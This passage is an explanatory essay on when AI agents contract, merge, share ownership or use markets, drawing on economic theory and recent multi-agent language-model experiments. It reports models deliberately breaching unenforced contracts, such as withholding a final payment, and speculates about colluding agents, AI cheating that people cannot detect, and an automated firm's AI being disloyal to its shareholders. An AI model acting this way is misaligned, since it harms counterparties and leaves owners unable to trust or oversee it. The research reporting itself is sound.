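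Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracting with a single controller that chose every agent's actions to maximise their total reward, which is close to a merger. Contracting reached the highest possible total in the prisoner's dilemma at all three group sizes. In the three longer environments, it matched or beat the controller in almost every case, and far exceeded it in many. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who had enough room to avoid each other and did best when trained separately without a contract.

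In the harder environments, these results depended on a special training method. The agents practised under randomly chosen contracts for the first nine-tenths of training and then learned which ones to propose and accept. With ordinary training, contracting fell behind in Cleanup with four or eight agents.

Contracting beat the controller because the controller had a harder learning problem, not because separate goals are better than a shared one. A controller for eight agents with four actions each has to choose among 65,536 combinations, which makes learning slow. A merged agent that could search them well would do at least as well as the contracting agents, since it could copy their moves. The researchers designed the form of each contract by hand and left the agents to choose one number, such as a payment between 0 and 0.2 per piece of waste. The experiments are therefore good evidence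 that selfish learners can use a suitable contract, but weak evidence that they could invent one.

### When several agents make offers

In the theorem, only one agent can propose contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues show that if several can, the total may fall short of the best possible, because an agent may use its own contract to improve its fallback for when another agent makes an offer.

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) discusses a more striking failure, which the economists Jackson and Wilkie had identified earlier. Suppose each player can bind itself to make payments without the others' agreement. Consider two drivers heading towards each other. If the first swerves and the second goes straight, they get 1 and 2 respectively. If the first goes straight and the second swerves, they get 2 and 0. If both swerve, each gets 0. If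 both go straight, they crash and each gets −10.

The total is highest, at 3, when the first driver swerves and the second goes straight. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 points if that happens. The first driver would then get −19 by swerving while the second goes straight, which is worse than crashing, so it will go straight whatever the second does. The second driver then has to swerve to avoid a crash. As a result, the first driver gets 2 instead of 1, the total falls from 3 to 2, and the first driver never pays the 20 points.

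Geffner and colleagues propose that players make promises in small, capped steps, and that any player can end the process after each step. In one of their games, both players get 0 if they both choose A, and they get 10 and −3 if they both choose B. If only one chooses B, each gets −2. In each round, the first player promises to give the second one more point if both choose B. After six rounds, they would get 4 and 3 from choosing B together. If anyone departs from the plan, the players end the process and choose A. Because each step is small, no single promise can make this fallback unstable. Geffner and colleagues prove that in nearly all finite games, this procedure can support any division of the highest total payoff that leaves every player better off than in the original equilibrium. Players still have to agree on which division they want.

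Language models can draft contracts themselves. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed six models from 2024 and 2025 to maximise their own points in four small games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each model proposed a contract with payments that depended on the players' actions. The models voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if they accepted it.

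Contracts raised the average payoff from 0.07 without any mechanism to 0.80, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates. The next best mechanism, a mediator that plays on behalf of those who delegate to it, reached 0.70. In a simulation where better-scoring models gradually replaced the others, payoffs under contracts rose to almost exactly 1.

Voting helped because the group often needed only one well-designed proposal. Individual proposals were less reliable. In a game about entrusting money to a partner, most models wrote contracts that secured cooperation only 50% to 67% of the time.

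The gains were also uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and was sometimes too generous. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting every contract and defecting remains an equilibrium, and that some benefits, such as an object's sentimental value, are hard to transfer.

### Actions nobody can verify

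A contract can only penalise what the enforcer can establish. B may know that A did careless work but be unable to prove it. Economists call such an action observable but not verifiable. In the game, a court that sees only a total of 5 knows that one agent defected but not which one, so it can't tell who should pay the other.

The parties can tie payment to something easier to measure than effort. A supplier might owe a fine for every missed delivery, however hard it tried. This gives it a reason to work but also makes it pay for bad luck, so it may ask for a higher price or refuse the job.

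Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, built a test in which both problems arise. A customer and a caterer negotiate a contract for meals that covers 11 weeks, alternating between payment and production. The caterer faces changing ingredient prices, spoilage and lost deliveries, none of which the customer can see. A clause excusing shortfalls caused by spoilage would therefore rely on the caterer's word.

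Nobody enforces these contracts, so the test also shows what happens without the theorem's third assumption. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played against programs that kept the contract for as long as the other side did. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke it in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. As suppliers, the three models broke it in 16% to 42% of games. The models were no more reliable when the contracts were easier to keep.

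Much of this behaviour was obedience, because the prompts told the models to maximise their own payoff. When prompts forbade being the first to breach or described institutional incentives to comply, breaches fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% of games. In an analysis of the models' reasoning, 94% of customers' breaches were judged deliberate, but only 56% of suppliers'. Fining every late delivery would therefore also punish many accidental breaches.

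As Dai pointed out, agents that merge only have to check their successor once. Parties to a contract have to verify every action, but if they make a mistake, they lose one fine or one delivery instead of everything they own.

### Private information

Contracts can also fail before anyone signs. Suppose a seller and a buyer each value the seller's machine at between $0 and $100, with every value equally likely, and each knows only its own value. Both could gain from a sale whenever the buyer values the machine more, but the buyer has a reason to claim a low value and the seller a high one.

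Suppose the buyer and seller of a machine submit sealed bids and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's. In the best-known equilibrium, a buyer who values the machine at $60 bids about $48, and a seller who values it at $50 asks about $58, so they miss a $10 gain. Under these strategies, they trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. This happens 28% of the time, although a sale would be worthwhile 50% of the time. The trades they miss tend to have small gains, so the parties still get 84% of the available gains.

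Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an item, and either value might be higher, no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile sale without sometimes forcing one of them into a bad deal or using outside money.

Suppose a broker wants a buyer and a seller to say honestly how much they value an item. The buyer will tell the truth if the price it pays doesn't depend on its own claim, so the broker charges it the seller's value of $50. For the same reason, the broker pays the seller the buyer's value of $60. Both are now honest, but the broker loses $10. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that no cleverer scheme avoids this problem.

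In Hanson's safe, copies of the buyer and the seller examine a deal and report only yes or no. The seller's copy could still lie about the lowest price it would take, so the safe would not remove this problem by itself. It would work if the copies could prove such claims, for example by letting each other inspect their minds.

Merging only partly avoids the difficulty. Once two agents have merged and pooled their information, their successor can put the machine where it is most valuable. But they must first agree on the weight w, and each has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do alone. If they can inspect each other closely enough to prevent this, they could also use what they learn to write a better contract.

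Language models sometimes negotiate badly for other reasons. In the catering test, Sajja and colleagues found that about 15% of negotiated contracts would leave at least one side worse off than no deal, even if both kept to them. In one environment with large random shocks, only three of nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better, without revealing private information. Even when negotiation takes little time or money, agents may therefore not reach the outcome Coase described.

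### Situations nobody foresaw

Unlike a contract, which applies only to what its terms cover, a merged agent's utility function also ranks outcomes that nobody had thought of when the parties agreed on it. Suppose that after A and B sign their contract, A discovers a third option, stalling, which gives A 4 points and B nothing if B cooperates. The contract fines defection but doesn't mention stalling, so A stalls and gets 4 points instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. A merged agent with equal weights would still cooperate, because cooperation gives a total of 6 points and stalling gives only 4.

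Economists call an agreement incomplete if it leaves some future situations or actions unregulated. Sajja and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The contract may allow several actions without specifying which is right, or it may require something that has become impossible, such as cooking meals with ingredients that never arrived.

The parties can add contingency clauses that specify what happens if something goes wrong. A caterer that falls short could deliver the missing meals later, provide a substitute of equal value or accept a smaller payment. Calculations for the catering test showed that such clauses could make both sides better off without making the contract harder to keep. However, the models agreed on contracts with no contingency clauses. When prompted, they included more clauses, but these did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to satisfy.

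The parties could also write a contract in ordinary language and let someone interpret it as events unfold. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tested this with six language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Two players cross a board of coloured tiles and pay for each step with a chip of that tile's colour. One player starts with red chips but no blue ones, and the other with blue but no red, so they may need to pay for each other's steps. Without a contract, the players failed to make about a third of the payments they had promised.

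In one version, the players agreed on which tiles they would cover for each other, and a program enforced the agreement. This raised their joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player could finish alone, the weaker player's reward rose by 68% and the stronger player's did not change significantly. This is far from the theorem's result, in which the proposer takes the entire gain. One possible reason is that the stronger players failed to spot profitable terms.

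In another version, the negotiation served as the contract, and a separate language model judged at each turn whether it covered a move. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both players finished in 46% of games under this contract, 61% without any contract, and 79% with the program-enforced list.

The terms players agreed to in ordinary language were no worse than those in the list. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 tiles per game, but the players needed four, so they had to make further deals during play. They made half as many of these deals with the ordinary-language contract as with the list. When they refused one, they cited the contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% with the list. An incomplete contract can therefore be worse than none if the parties treat it as complete.

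Most of the models played each board only once, and the boards contained nothing unexpected, so the players could in principle have listed every tile they needed. In a longer relationship they couldn't list everything, but they can agree in advance on who decides anything the contract doesn't cover. The owner of an asset has that right.

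## When is owning an asset better than contracting for it?

Suppose a bakery rents an oven under a contract that covers bread, and a customer asks for pizza. The contract doesn't mention pizza, so the oven's owner can refuse or charge the bakery extra. The owner has what economists call a residual control right, which is the right to decide how an asset is used wherever no contract says otherwise. If the bakery owned the oven, it could bake the pizza without asking. Ownership therefore helps agents whose contracts have gaps, but it also gives the owner power over everyone else who needs the asset.

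### Why firms exist

In 1937, Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because buying everything on the market has costs. A company without employees would have to find someone and agree on a price for every task, whereas a manager can tell an employee what to do next. Managing people has costs too, and these limit how large a firm can grow. If finding and bargaining with an outside cleaner costs a company $3 per visit, it will employ its own cleaner if supervision costs $2 per visit, but use the outside one if supervision costs $4.

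In the 1970s, economists, starting with Oliver Williamson, turned to investments that are worth much more in one relationship than anywhere else (Langlois 2026, *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design*). Once a supplier has built a factory next to its only customer, the customer can threaten to leave unless the supplier lowers its price. Economists call this hold-up. A supplier that expects it may demand costly safeguards or refuse to build the factory.

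Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1986, and Hart and John Moore in 1990, explained how ownership changes bargaining. The owner decides whatever the contract leaves open, a right called residual control, and can withhold the asset if bargaining fails. Langlois traces the idea of residual control to Frank Knight, who argued in 1921 that people facing an uncertain future often don't know what their options will be.

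In this theory, a merger of two companies only changes who owns what. The buyer gains control of the other company's machines and patents, but the people who work there keep their own goals. Dai's AIs would also merge their goals, so their successor would have a single set.

### A hold-up example

A supplier can spend 70 to develop a part that is worth 100 to one buyer and 20 to anyone else. Developing it would create a gain of 30. But once the supplier has spent the 70, it can't get the money back, and the buyer knows this.

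They then bargain over the price. Without a deal, the supplier can sell the part elsewhere for 20, and the buyer gets nothing. A deal creates 100, which is 80 more than they would have without it. If they split this 80 equally, the supplier gets 20 + 40 = 60 and loses 10 overall. The supplier expects this loss, so it never develops the part.

A contract that fixed the price at 75 in advance would solve the problem if the buyer and supplier could describe the part precisely enough for a court. If they can't, the buyer can claim the part isn't what they agreed on and reopen the bargaining. An advance payment doesn't help either if nobody can verify the supplier's work. Suppose the buyer pays 15 up front. The supplier ends up with 15 + 60 − 70 = 5 if it develops the part, and with 15 if it does nothing.

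Now suppose the supplier owns the machine in which the buyer uses the part. If bargaining fails, the supplier can run the machine itself, less skilfully than the buyer would, and get 60 out of the part. A deal now adds only 40, so the price rises to 60 + 20 = 80. The supplier develops the part and earns 10. The buyer earns 20, which is more than it would earn by owning the machine without the part.

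More competition among buyers could have the same effect. If a second buyer would pay 90 for the part, the supplier could get 90 + 5 = 95 from the first buyer, no matter who owned the machine.

### What the buyer loses

Suppose the buyer can also invest 15 in training its staff to use the machine better. Training raises the part's value to the buyer from 100 to 120. Trained staff can also earn 16 by using the machine with an ordinary part from another supplier, but only if the buyer owns the machine.

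When two agents split the gain from a deal equally, each keeps half of any increase in what they can earn together, plus half of any increase in what it could earn alone. If the buyer owns the machine, training raises their joint earnings by 20 and what the buyer could earn alone by 16. The buyer keeps half of each, or 18 in total, which is more than the training's cost of 15, so it pays for the training. If the supplier owns the machine, training doesn't raise what the buyer could earn alone. The buyer would then gain only 10, so it doesn't train anyone.

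| Arrangement | Supplier develops the part? | Buyer trains its staff? | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer owns the machine | no | yes | 16 − 15 = 1 |
| Supplier owns the machine | yes | no | 100 − 70 = 30 |
| Supplier and buyer merge | yes | yes | 120 − 85 = 35 |

A merged agent makes both investments because each brings in more than it costs. Its parts don't bargain with each other, so it doesn't matter which could earn more alone. Separate agents can get 30 of the 35 by giving the machine to the supplier, but no choice of owner gets them all 35. In general, the asset should go to the agent whose investment matters more and responds more to ownership.

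### When knowledge can be copied

Much of what people know about their work can't be transferred to a new owner the way a machine can, because they have never written it down and may not be able to. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use the theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore to ask what happens when AI can record this knowledge and pass it on.

The model has a headquarters and two local managers, for example the managers of two cafés in a chain. A manager who owns her shop and ovens has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could still use that knowledge if talks with the chain broke down. As long as only she has this knowledge, the headquarters can't do anything useful with the ovens without her. Giving the ovens to the headquarters would then weaken her incentive without strengthening anyone else's, so she should own them.

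Once software has recorded what she knows, the headquarters can own the knowledge and the ovens together. Whether it should depends on two numbers. Let m be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when the headquarters directs both cafés together. Let a be the value of that effort when the manager works alone with her own café, as a fraction of its value when she works with the headquarters. Central ownership is certainly better if

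m > 1 + 3a.

If a is 0.2, for example, central direction has to make effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

The headquarters also needs time to digest all this information. If it can keep track of only K out of N cafés, the condition becomes

m > (N/K) × (1 + a(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and a = 0.2, m must exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can follow five of them, but only about 1.2 if it can follow all ten. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K and make more knowledge transferable, which would make firms larger and local managers less independent.

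They find early signs of this in retail. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The four largest US retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of that rise happened long before modern AI, and better information technology is only one possible cause.

Conversely, if a headquarters can copy its expertise to the cafés, they may do well enough as independent businesses. Distance matters too, since a rover on Mars can't wait up to 21 minutes for an answer from Earth. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect contracts between machines to remain incomplete, because AI agents would create situations for each other that nobody had planned for. Some machines may therefore need control over assets, for the same reasons people do.

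Copying can make hold-up worse. Suppose the supplier spends its 70 on learning a skill instead of developing a part, and the buyer can copy the skill after seeing it once. The buyer then has no reason to pay for it, and the supplier is left with at most the 20 it can get elsewhere. To make the investment worthwhile, the supplier needs legal rights over the skill or a way to keep it secret. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects intellectual property to become more valuable as labour becomes easy to copy. A carmaker could run as many AI engineers as it liked and still lack the driving data that a competitor had collected.

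### Would one firm do everything?

If AI lowers the cost of coordination enough, Coase's limit on the size of firms might disappear. Hadfield and Koh argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that many obstacles to ever-larger firms come from human nature. People exchange information slowly, and most of them dislike work, so firms have to monitor them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers might be able to give them goals that leave no reason to shirk. In one economic model the paper describes, falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms operating across many industries.

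Hadfield and Koh also see reasons for doubt. Developers can't be sure what goals their AI systems have, so they can't be sure they have removed the wish to cheat. AI agents may also find ways to cheat that people can't detect. And a firm staffed by copies of one AI would make the same mistake everywhere at once.

Dai made the stronger claim in 2019 that people with different goals often can't get honest information from each other, but copies of one AI can, because they all want the same thing. Suppose a company makes a component for 10 and sells it for 30, because most customers will pay that much. A customer who values the component at 20 doesn't buy it, although any price between 10 and 20 would benefit both. The company can't offer a discount to this customer alone, since all the others would claim to value the component at 20 too. If copies of one AI run both the company and the customer's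 business, they can tell each other the truth and trade at 10.

Dai concluded that monopolies in different industries would have good reason to merge, and that an economy would be most efficient if a single AI controlled everything. By this reasoning, countries that prevented this for political reasons would fall behind the others.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah disputed several parts of this. When he worked in large companies, his problem was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand, not that he wanted something different from the company, so sharing a goal with his employer wouldn't have helped. He also expected governments to keep blocking mergers. Dai's point about countries assumes that inefficient ones lose out, but Shah noted that a country doesn't vanish because its economy is less efficient, except perhaps through war.

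Dai answered the point about complexity with what Hanson calls the "divisions" model. Each division of a firm works like a separate company, and a chief executive steps in only in the rare cases when coordinating the divisions would create value. Human firms have trouble working this way because division heads pursue their own aims. If everyone wanted the same thing, the firm could keep growing without anyone understanding all of it.

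Shah replied that the divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so the chief executive would lose one way of telling which divisions were good. Dai suggested keeping separate accounts and closing divisions that lost money. Shah thought this was a good point, but he had imagined each division becoming the only supplier in its field, which would leave the firm with nobody to replace it. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims cost firms considerably more than other coordination problems do. Dai still had some doubt, mainly because Hanson had pointed out that agents with identical values can coordinate badly. Dai couldn't find out what else Hanson thought coordination depended on.

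Separate accounts are also only as informative as the prices in them. A division that sells all its output to other divisions makes a profit or a loss depending on what the firm decides to charge itself. Patel's essay raises a similar problem, drawing on the writer Gwern Branwen. Planning inside a firm can be more efficient than a market in the short run, but it can drift away from what customers want unless profits and losses in a real market correct it. For this reason, Patel doesn't think it inevitable that one firm will take over the whole economy. (He was only 25% confident in his picture of automated firms as a whole.)

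An automated firm might also have worse agency problems with its owners. In a footnote, Patel points out that the AI running such a firm would know everything that happens in it, while the shareholders would know no more than they do today. Shared goals among the copies remove conflicts inside the firm but don't make the copies loyal to its owners.

### Minds that pool their knowledge

Some writers expect AI systems to give up trade altogether. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an essay criticising economists' views of AI, asks why AI systems would stay separate enough to need it. People use prices because nobody can see everyone's wants and costs, and contracts because they can't read each other's minds to check a promise. An AI that has mastered contract law could instead give another AI years of experience within milliseconds by sending its weights, the numbers that store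 what a neural network has learned. The essay also argues that training a separate AI for each job makes little economic sense, because the best general models already outperform specialised ones at almost every task.

Commenters on the essay doubted that pooling would be so easy. Even an AI that is good at everything needs to know the details of its particular job, and it can take in only a limited amount of information at once. If each copy keeps learning by changing its own weights, the copies may diverge until they can no longer exchange what they have learned. The essay's author replied that most jobs can't involve that much detail, since people become competent at them within six months to three years, and that an AI could pass on a summary.

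Another commenter compared borrowed weights to borrowed software, which takes work to integrate and may contain something malicious. The risk of malice is serious for selfish agents, because an AI that installs another AI's weights lets the other change how it thinks. It has to check the weights first, much as Dai's merging AIs have to check their successor.

Pooled knowledge also doesn't give agents a common goal. The two robots that fought over a barrel of oil would still fight over it if each knew everything the other knew. The essay explains how AIs might spread information without prices, but agents with self-regarding goals would still need some way to settle who gets what.

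### Market rules inside an AI system

Several research groups have instead used markets to coordinate AI agents. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built small societies of agents that all run on the same language model and differ only in their instructions. Each agent has a balance of virtual money, a fixed bid, and a condition for when it is ready to act. At each step of a task, the ready agent with the highest bid acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent to act pays the system, and the last one collects the reward for solving the task.

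For example, suppose a planner bids 2, an executor 5 and a verifier 8, and a correct solution earns 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 5 from the executor. The executor receives 8 from the verifier, and the verifier collects the 10. Their profits are 3, 3 and 2, respectively. If the solution is wrong, the verifier loses 8 while the other two still make a profit. But a verifier that keeps buying bad work will go bankrupt, and the planner and executor will lose their customer.

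Every agent also pays rent from time to time, so agents that do nothing useful run out of money. The system replaces bankrupt agents with corrected versions of failed agents or modified copies of rich ones. The system sets each new agent's bid slightly above its competitors' bids, so that the agent wins its first auction and gets tested.

In the most widely reported result, a society of agents built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B improved with practice from 15.9% to 57.0% correct on a set of competition maths problems, compared with a published 51.9% for the same model working alone. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the Harvard institute where some of the researchers work, highlights these figures. However, 57.0% was the best run, and the average was 43.9%, below the single model's score. The society was at a disadvantage in one respect, because its agents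 could write only short answers at each step.

On financial research questions, the society did better than a single agent even on average, scoring 52.5% against 45.0%. Each of its agents could use only one of four tools, while the single agent could use all of them. Without the auctions, the average fell to 48.0%, a drop of less than one question on a 20-question test. When the system could not try out corrected versions of failed agents, the average fell to 26.0%. The evidence is stronger for replacing bad agents than for using auctions to choose who acts.

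The societies also outperformed single agents on two engineering problems. In a task about moving data cheaply between cloud providers, their solutions cost 673 on average over three attempts, compared with 930 for a single coding agent that improved its program by repeated mutation. On 24 chip-design problems, they averaged 39.3 on a measure that combines energy use and delay, where lower is better. A single agent with the same model scored 43.1.

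When Qi and colleagues added an agent with access to all the financial tools, it multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single copy, while the specialists kept growing in number. This supports the view that specialists can survive alongside a generalist, although both ran on the same model. John reports that the societies had only 10 to 17 agents, and that the researchers still plan to compare them with single models given the same amount of computing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies in which groups of language models often failed to beat a single one.

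The system doesn't need selfish agents, because they don't choose their bids and nothing in the design requires them to want money. The researchers tried letting the language models set the bids, but the fixed rule worked better. The result resembles Hanson's divisions, with one owner using prices to find out which parts of its organisation to keep. But Qi and colleagues acknowledge that agents colluding against the rest can survive, or even become a monopoly, if they don't lose money as a group.

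Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) built a market of self-interested agents in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*. Each agent combines a language model with a small network that learns how much to bid to increase the agent's own profit. As in Economy of Minds, each agent buys unfinished work, improves it and sells it to the next agent.

Their first test simulated a network of translators and produced something very like hold-up. Translating French directly into English cost $0.50, while going through Spanish cost only $0.02. But when only one agent could translate Spanish into English, it had no competitors, so it bid almost nothing for the Spanish text. The agent that translated French into Spanish couldn't cover its costs and went bankrupt. Each bankruptcy left other agents as the only buyers of somebody's work, and eventually the whole market collapsed. With four competing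 translators for each step, the market worked under all the bidding methods, so giving sellers more buyers solved the problem without changing who owned what.

Competitors that are too similar cause a different problem. If two identical agents each value a piece of work at 50 cents, they will bid each other up to 50 cents, and the winner will earn nothing. Gemp and colleagues argue that no agent would risk joining a market on those terms, and that no owner would enter a clone of its own agent. Agents in their market have to differ enough to make a profit while still being similar enough to compete.

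In another test, agents with access to separate collections of documents sold information to an agent that wrote the final answer. This market answered 73.4% of questions correctly, compared with 48.4% for a single agent using the same small model. A single agent with a larger model answered 78.8% correctly but cost about ten times as much as the market. On a different set of questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs, the market only matched a single agent with the same model and cost about eight times as much.

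Much of that extra cost came from a central model that rated how useful each agent would be at every step, so the market didn't run entirely on prices. The market also depended on good bidding. *MarketBench* (2026) notes that older market-based systems for allocating work function when agents can accurately price their own costs and limits, and that language models without special training judge both poorly. When Gemp and colleagues trained the document market's bidders with a different standard learning method, the bidders gradually began to bid too little, and the market answered only 40% of questions correctly, fewer than the single agent with the same small model.

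## Does a share of the output make selfish agents pull together?

Several agents can own an asset together and divide what it earns. Each then gains when the asset earns more, which gives them something like a common goal. But an agent that owns a tenth of the asset gets only a tenth of what its extra work brings in, while bearing the whole cost of that work.

### Working for a share

Suppose n agents each choose how much effort e to put in. The team's output is the sum of their efforts, and effort e costs an agent e²/2. The marginal cost of effort is then e, while its marginal output is always 1. A merged agent that maximizes the surplus, meaning output minus total cost, therefore sets every e to 1. Each member produces 1 at a cost of 1/2, so the total surplus is n/2.

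Separate agents who split the output equally each receive 1/n of what they add, so each stops at e = 1/n. Their surplus is

n × (1/n − 1/(2n²)) = 1 − 1/(2n),

which is (2n − 1)/n² of what the merged agent achieves.

| Agents | Effort of each sharer | Surplus if merged | Surplus if shared | Fraction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.95 | 19% |
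| 100 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.995 | 2% |

Unequal shares lower the surplus here. If one of two agents gets 80% of the output, their efforts are 0.8 and 0.2, and the surplus is 0.66, compared with 0.75 under an equal split.

Ten agents who share their output end up with 0.095 each, while an agent that works alone and keeps what it makes gets 0.5. Agents who can tell who produced what should therefore not share their output. Those who can't, such as two people carrying a piano or several AI agents writing one program, need some other arrangement.

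### Why no division of the output brings full effort

Bengt Holmström proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no sharing rule brings full effort if people can see only the total output and the rule always pays out exactly that total to the team. The result covers rules more complex than fixed shares, such as one that pays a bonus when output is high.

To see why, suppose agents A and B each work at effort 1 and together produce 2. If A cuts its effort to 0.9, it saves 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095, and output falls to 1.9. To deter A, the rule must pay it at least 0.095 less when output is 1.9. But output would also be 1.9 if B had cut its effort instead, so the rule must pay B at least 0.095 less too. Their combined pay must therefore fall by at least 0.19, but output has fallen by only 0.1. The rule would have to withhold at least 0.09 from the team, which it isn't allowed to do.

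Border (2004), in lecture notes that share the paper's title, gives the full proof. It covers any number of agents and allows pay rules that have sudden jumps, provided that output rises smoothly with effort and extra effort never becomes more productive as an agent works harder.

### An outsider who collects if the team fails

Holmström's remedy is to let someone outside the team take the withheld money. For example, a contract could pay each of the two agents 1 if output reaches 2. If output falls short, the agents get nothing and an outsider keeps whatever they produced. If B works fully, A gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 by also working fully, and at most 0 by doing less. The same is true for B, so both work fully and the outsider collects nothing.

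Other outcomes are also stable. If B does nothing, A would have to put in an effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 1, so A also does nothing. If A can convince B that it will put in only 0.6, B does best to put in 1.4. This costs B 0.98 and earns it 1, and the surplus is 0.84 instead of 1.

The outsider also gains from failure. It can offer A 0.6 to do nothing, which A prefers to the 0.5 it would get by working. B, unaware of the bribe, works as usual and produces 1. The outsider takes all of it and keeps 0.4 after paying A, while B gets nothing for its work. A better target wouldn't remove the temptation, because deterring slacking requires the team's pay to fall by more than its output, and whoever collects the difference profits from a small shortfall.

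Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, use the outsider's incentives to explain why such schemes are less common than active supervision, even though they would save the cost of supervising. The team could instead agree to destroy the money, but after a narrow miss every member would rather cancel the contract and share it out.

Agents that dislike risk may not need an outsider. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) studies a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of the agents when output is low. The spared agent is chosen at random and can receive what the others lose, so the money stays in the team. An agent that fears losing everything will work to avoid this lottery. An AI that only maximises its expected resources won't be deterred, because the agents' expected payments still add up to what the team produced, so Holmström's theorem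 still applies.

### A monitor who keeps what is left

Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, rely on supervision. A monitor watches the members of the team and has a separate contract with each, which it can change without affecting the others. The monitor keeps whatever remains after paying everyone, so it gains from any slacking it prevents, and nobody needs to monitor its effort. Unlike Holmström's outsider, it earns more when the team produces more.

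In the effort example, perfect monitoring adds 0.25 to the surplus of two agents and 4.05 to the surplus of ten. If monitoring costs 0.2 per agent, the two should accept some slacking, because a monitor would cost them 0.4. The ten should pay 2 for a monitor. But the members then work for wages instead of shares, and the monitor has a reason to accuse an honest worker of slacking so that it can pay that worker less.

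Data on human firms give some support to the idea that large groups have more trouble with incentives. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, showed that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when an employer sees only their joint output. They found that earlier evidence and their own analysis of the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, were consistent with this result. Small and large firms differ in many other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than an experiment that changed how a group was paid.

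### When an owner sells part of the firm

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that the directors of joint-stock companies, who manage other people's money, don't watch over it as anxiously as partners watch over their own. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) worked out who bears the resulting costs, which they called agency costs. These include the cost of monitoring the manager, what the manager spends on guaranteeing good behaviour, and the loss from the manager's different aims.

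In Jensen and Meckling's main example, a manager owns a whole firm and sells 5% of it. Each dollar of the firm's money spent on a nicer office now costs the manager only 95 cents, so the manager spends a little more on the office than before. But Jensen and Meckling thought the most important effect was probably that a manager with a smaller stake has less reason to go to the trouble of looking for profitable new ventures.

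In the effort example, an owner who works alone puts in an effort of 1 and has a surplus of 0.5. After selling half the firm, the owner puts in only 0.5. A buyer who foresees this pays 0.25 for half of the output and breaks even. The seller gets 0.25 from the buyer and 0.25 from the remaining half, and bears an effort cost of 0.125. This leaves the seller with 0.375, down from 0.5, so the seller bears the whole loss of 0.125.

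Jensen and Meckling proved that the seller bears the whole fall in the firm's value if buyers predict it correctly. The seller will still sell if the cash is worth enough elsewhere, and has a reason to hire auditors voluntarily because better monitoring raises the share price.

A seller who keeps a fraction α of the firm loses (1 − α)²/2. Selling the first 5% reduces the surplus by only 0.25%, while selling half reduces it by 25%. An AI that needs to raise a little money can therefore sell a few shares and hardly change its behaviour. If it sells most of the firm, the other owners will have to watch it.

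Jensen and Meckling also warned against treating a firm as a person with intentions. They compared its behaviour to a market's, where people with conflicting aims reach some balance. Shareholders may even disagree about what the firm should aim for.

### Do language models free-ride?

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns Holmström's model into a text game. Two agents each choose among several options, one of which is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. To find out, that other agent has to pay a fee k and give up a small task worth 0.35.

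In one experiment, scripted partners always did their part, so the team succeeded exactly when the tested model helped. Success was worth 1, and the model received a share α of it. A selfish agent should help only if α is above 0.35 + k, where k is a fee. With a fee of 0.10, it needs a share of more than 45%, although the team gains from its help at any share.

GPT-5.6 Sol behaved almost exactly like this selfish agent. Across nine fees, the share at which it started to help differed from the selfish agent's threshold by 0.013 on average. It never helped when its share was 0.05 below the threshold and always helped at 0.05 above. Nemotron-3 Ultra did nearly the same.

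Other models helped even when they lost more than they gained by helping. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3% of such cases and Fable 5 in 97.9%. Both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In their written reasoning, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the other agent from making an unsafe choice. They might help less often in a task where nobody is at risk.

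Fable 5's generosity also largely disappeared in the full game, where no scripts guaranteed that help would succeed. It looked up the other agent's hazard 55.6% of the time when this was free and 5.6% at a fee of 0.15, and its team never succeeded. Several models often wrote their answers in the wrong format, which caused some failures unrelated to selfishness.

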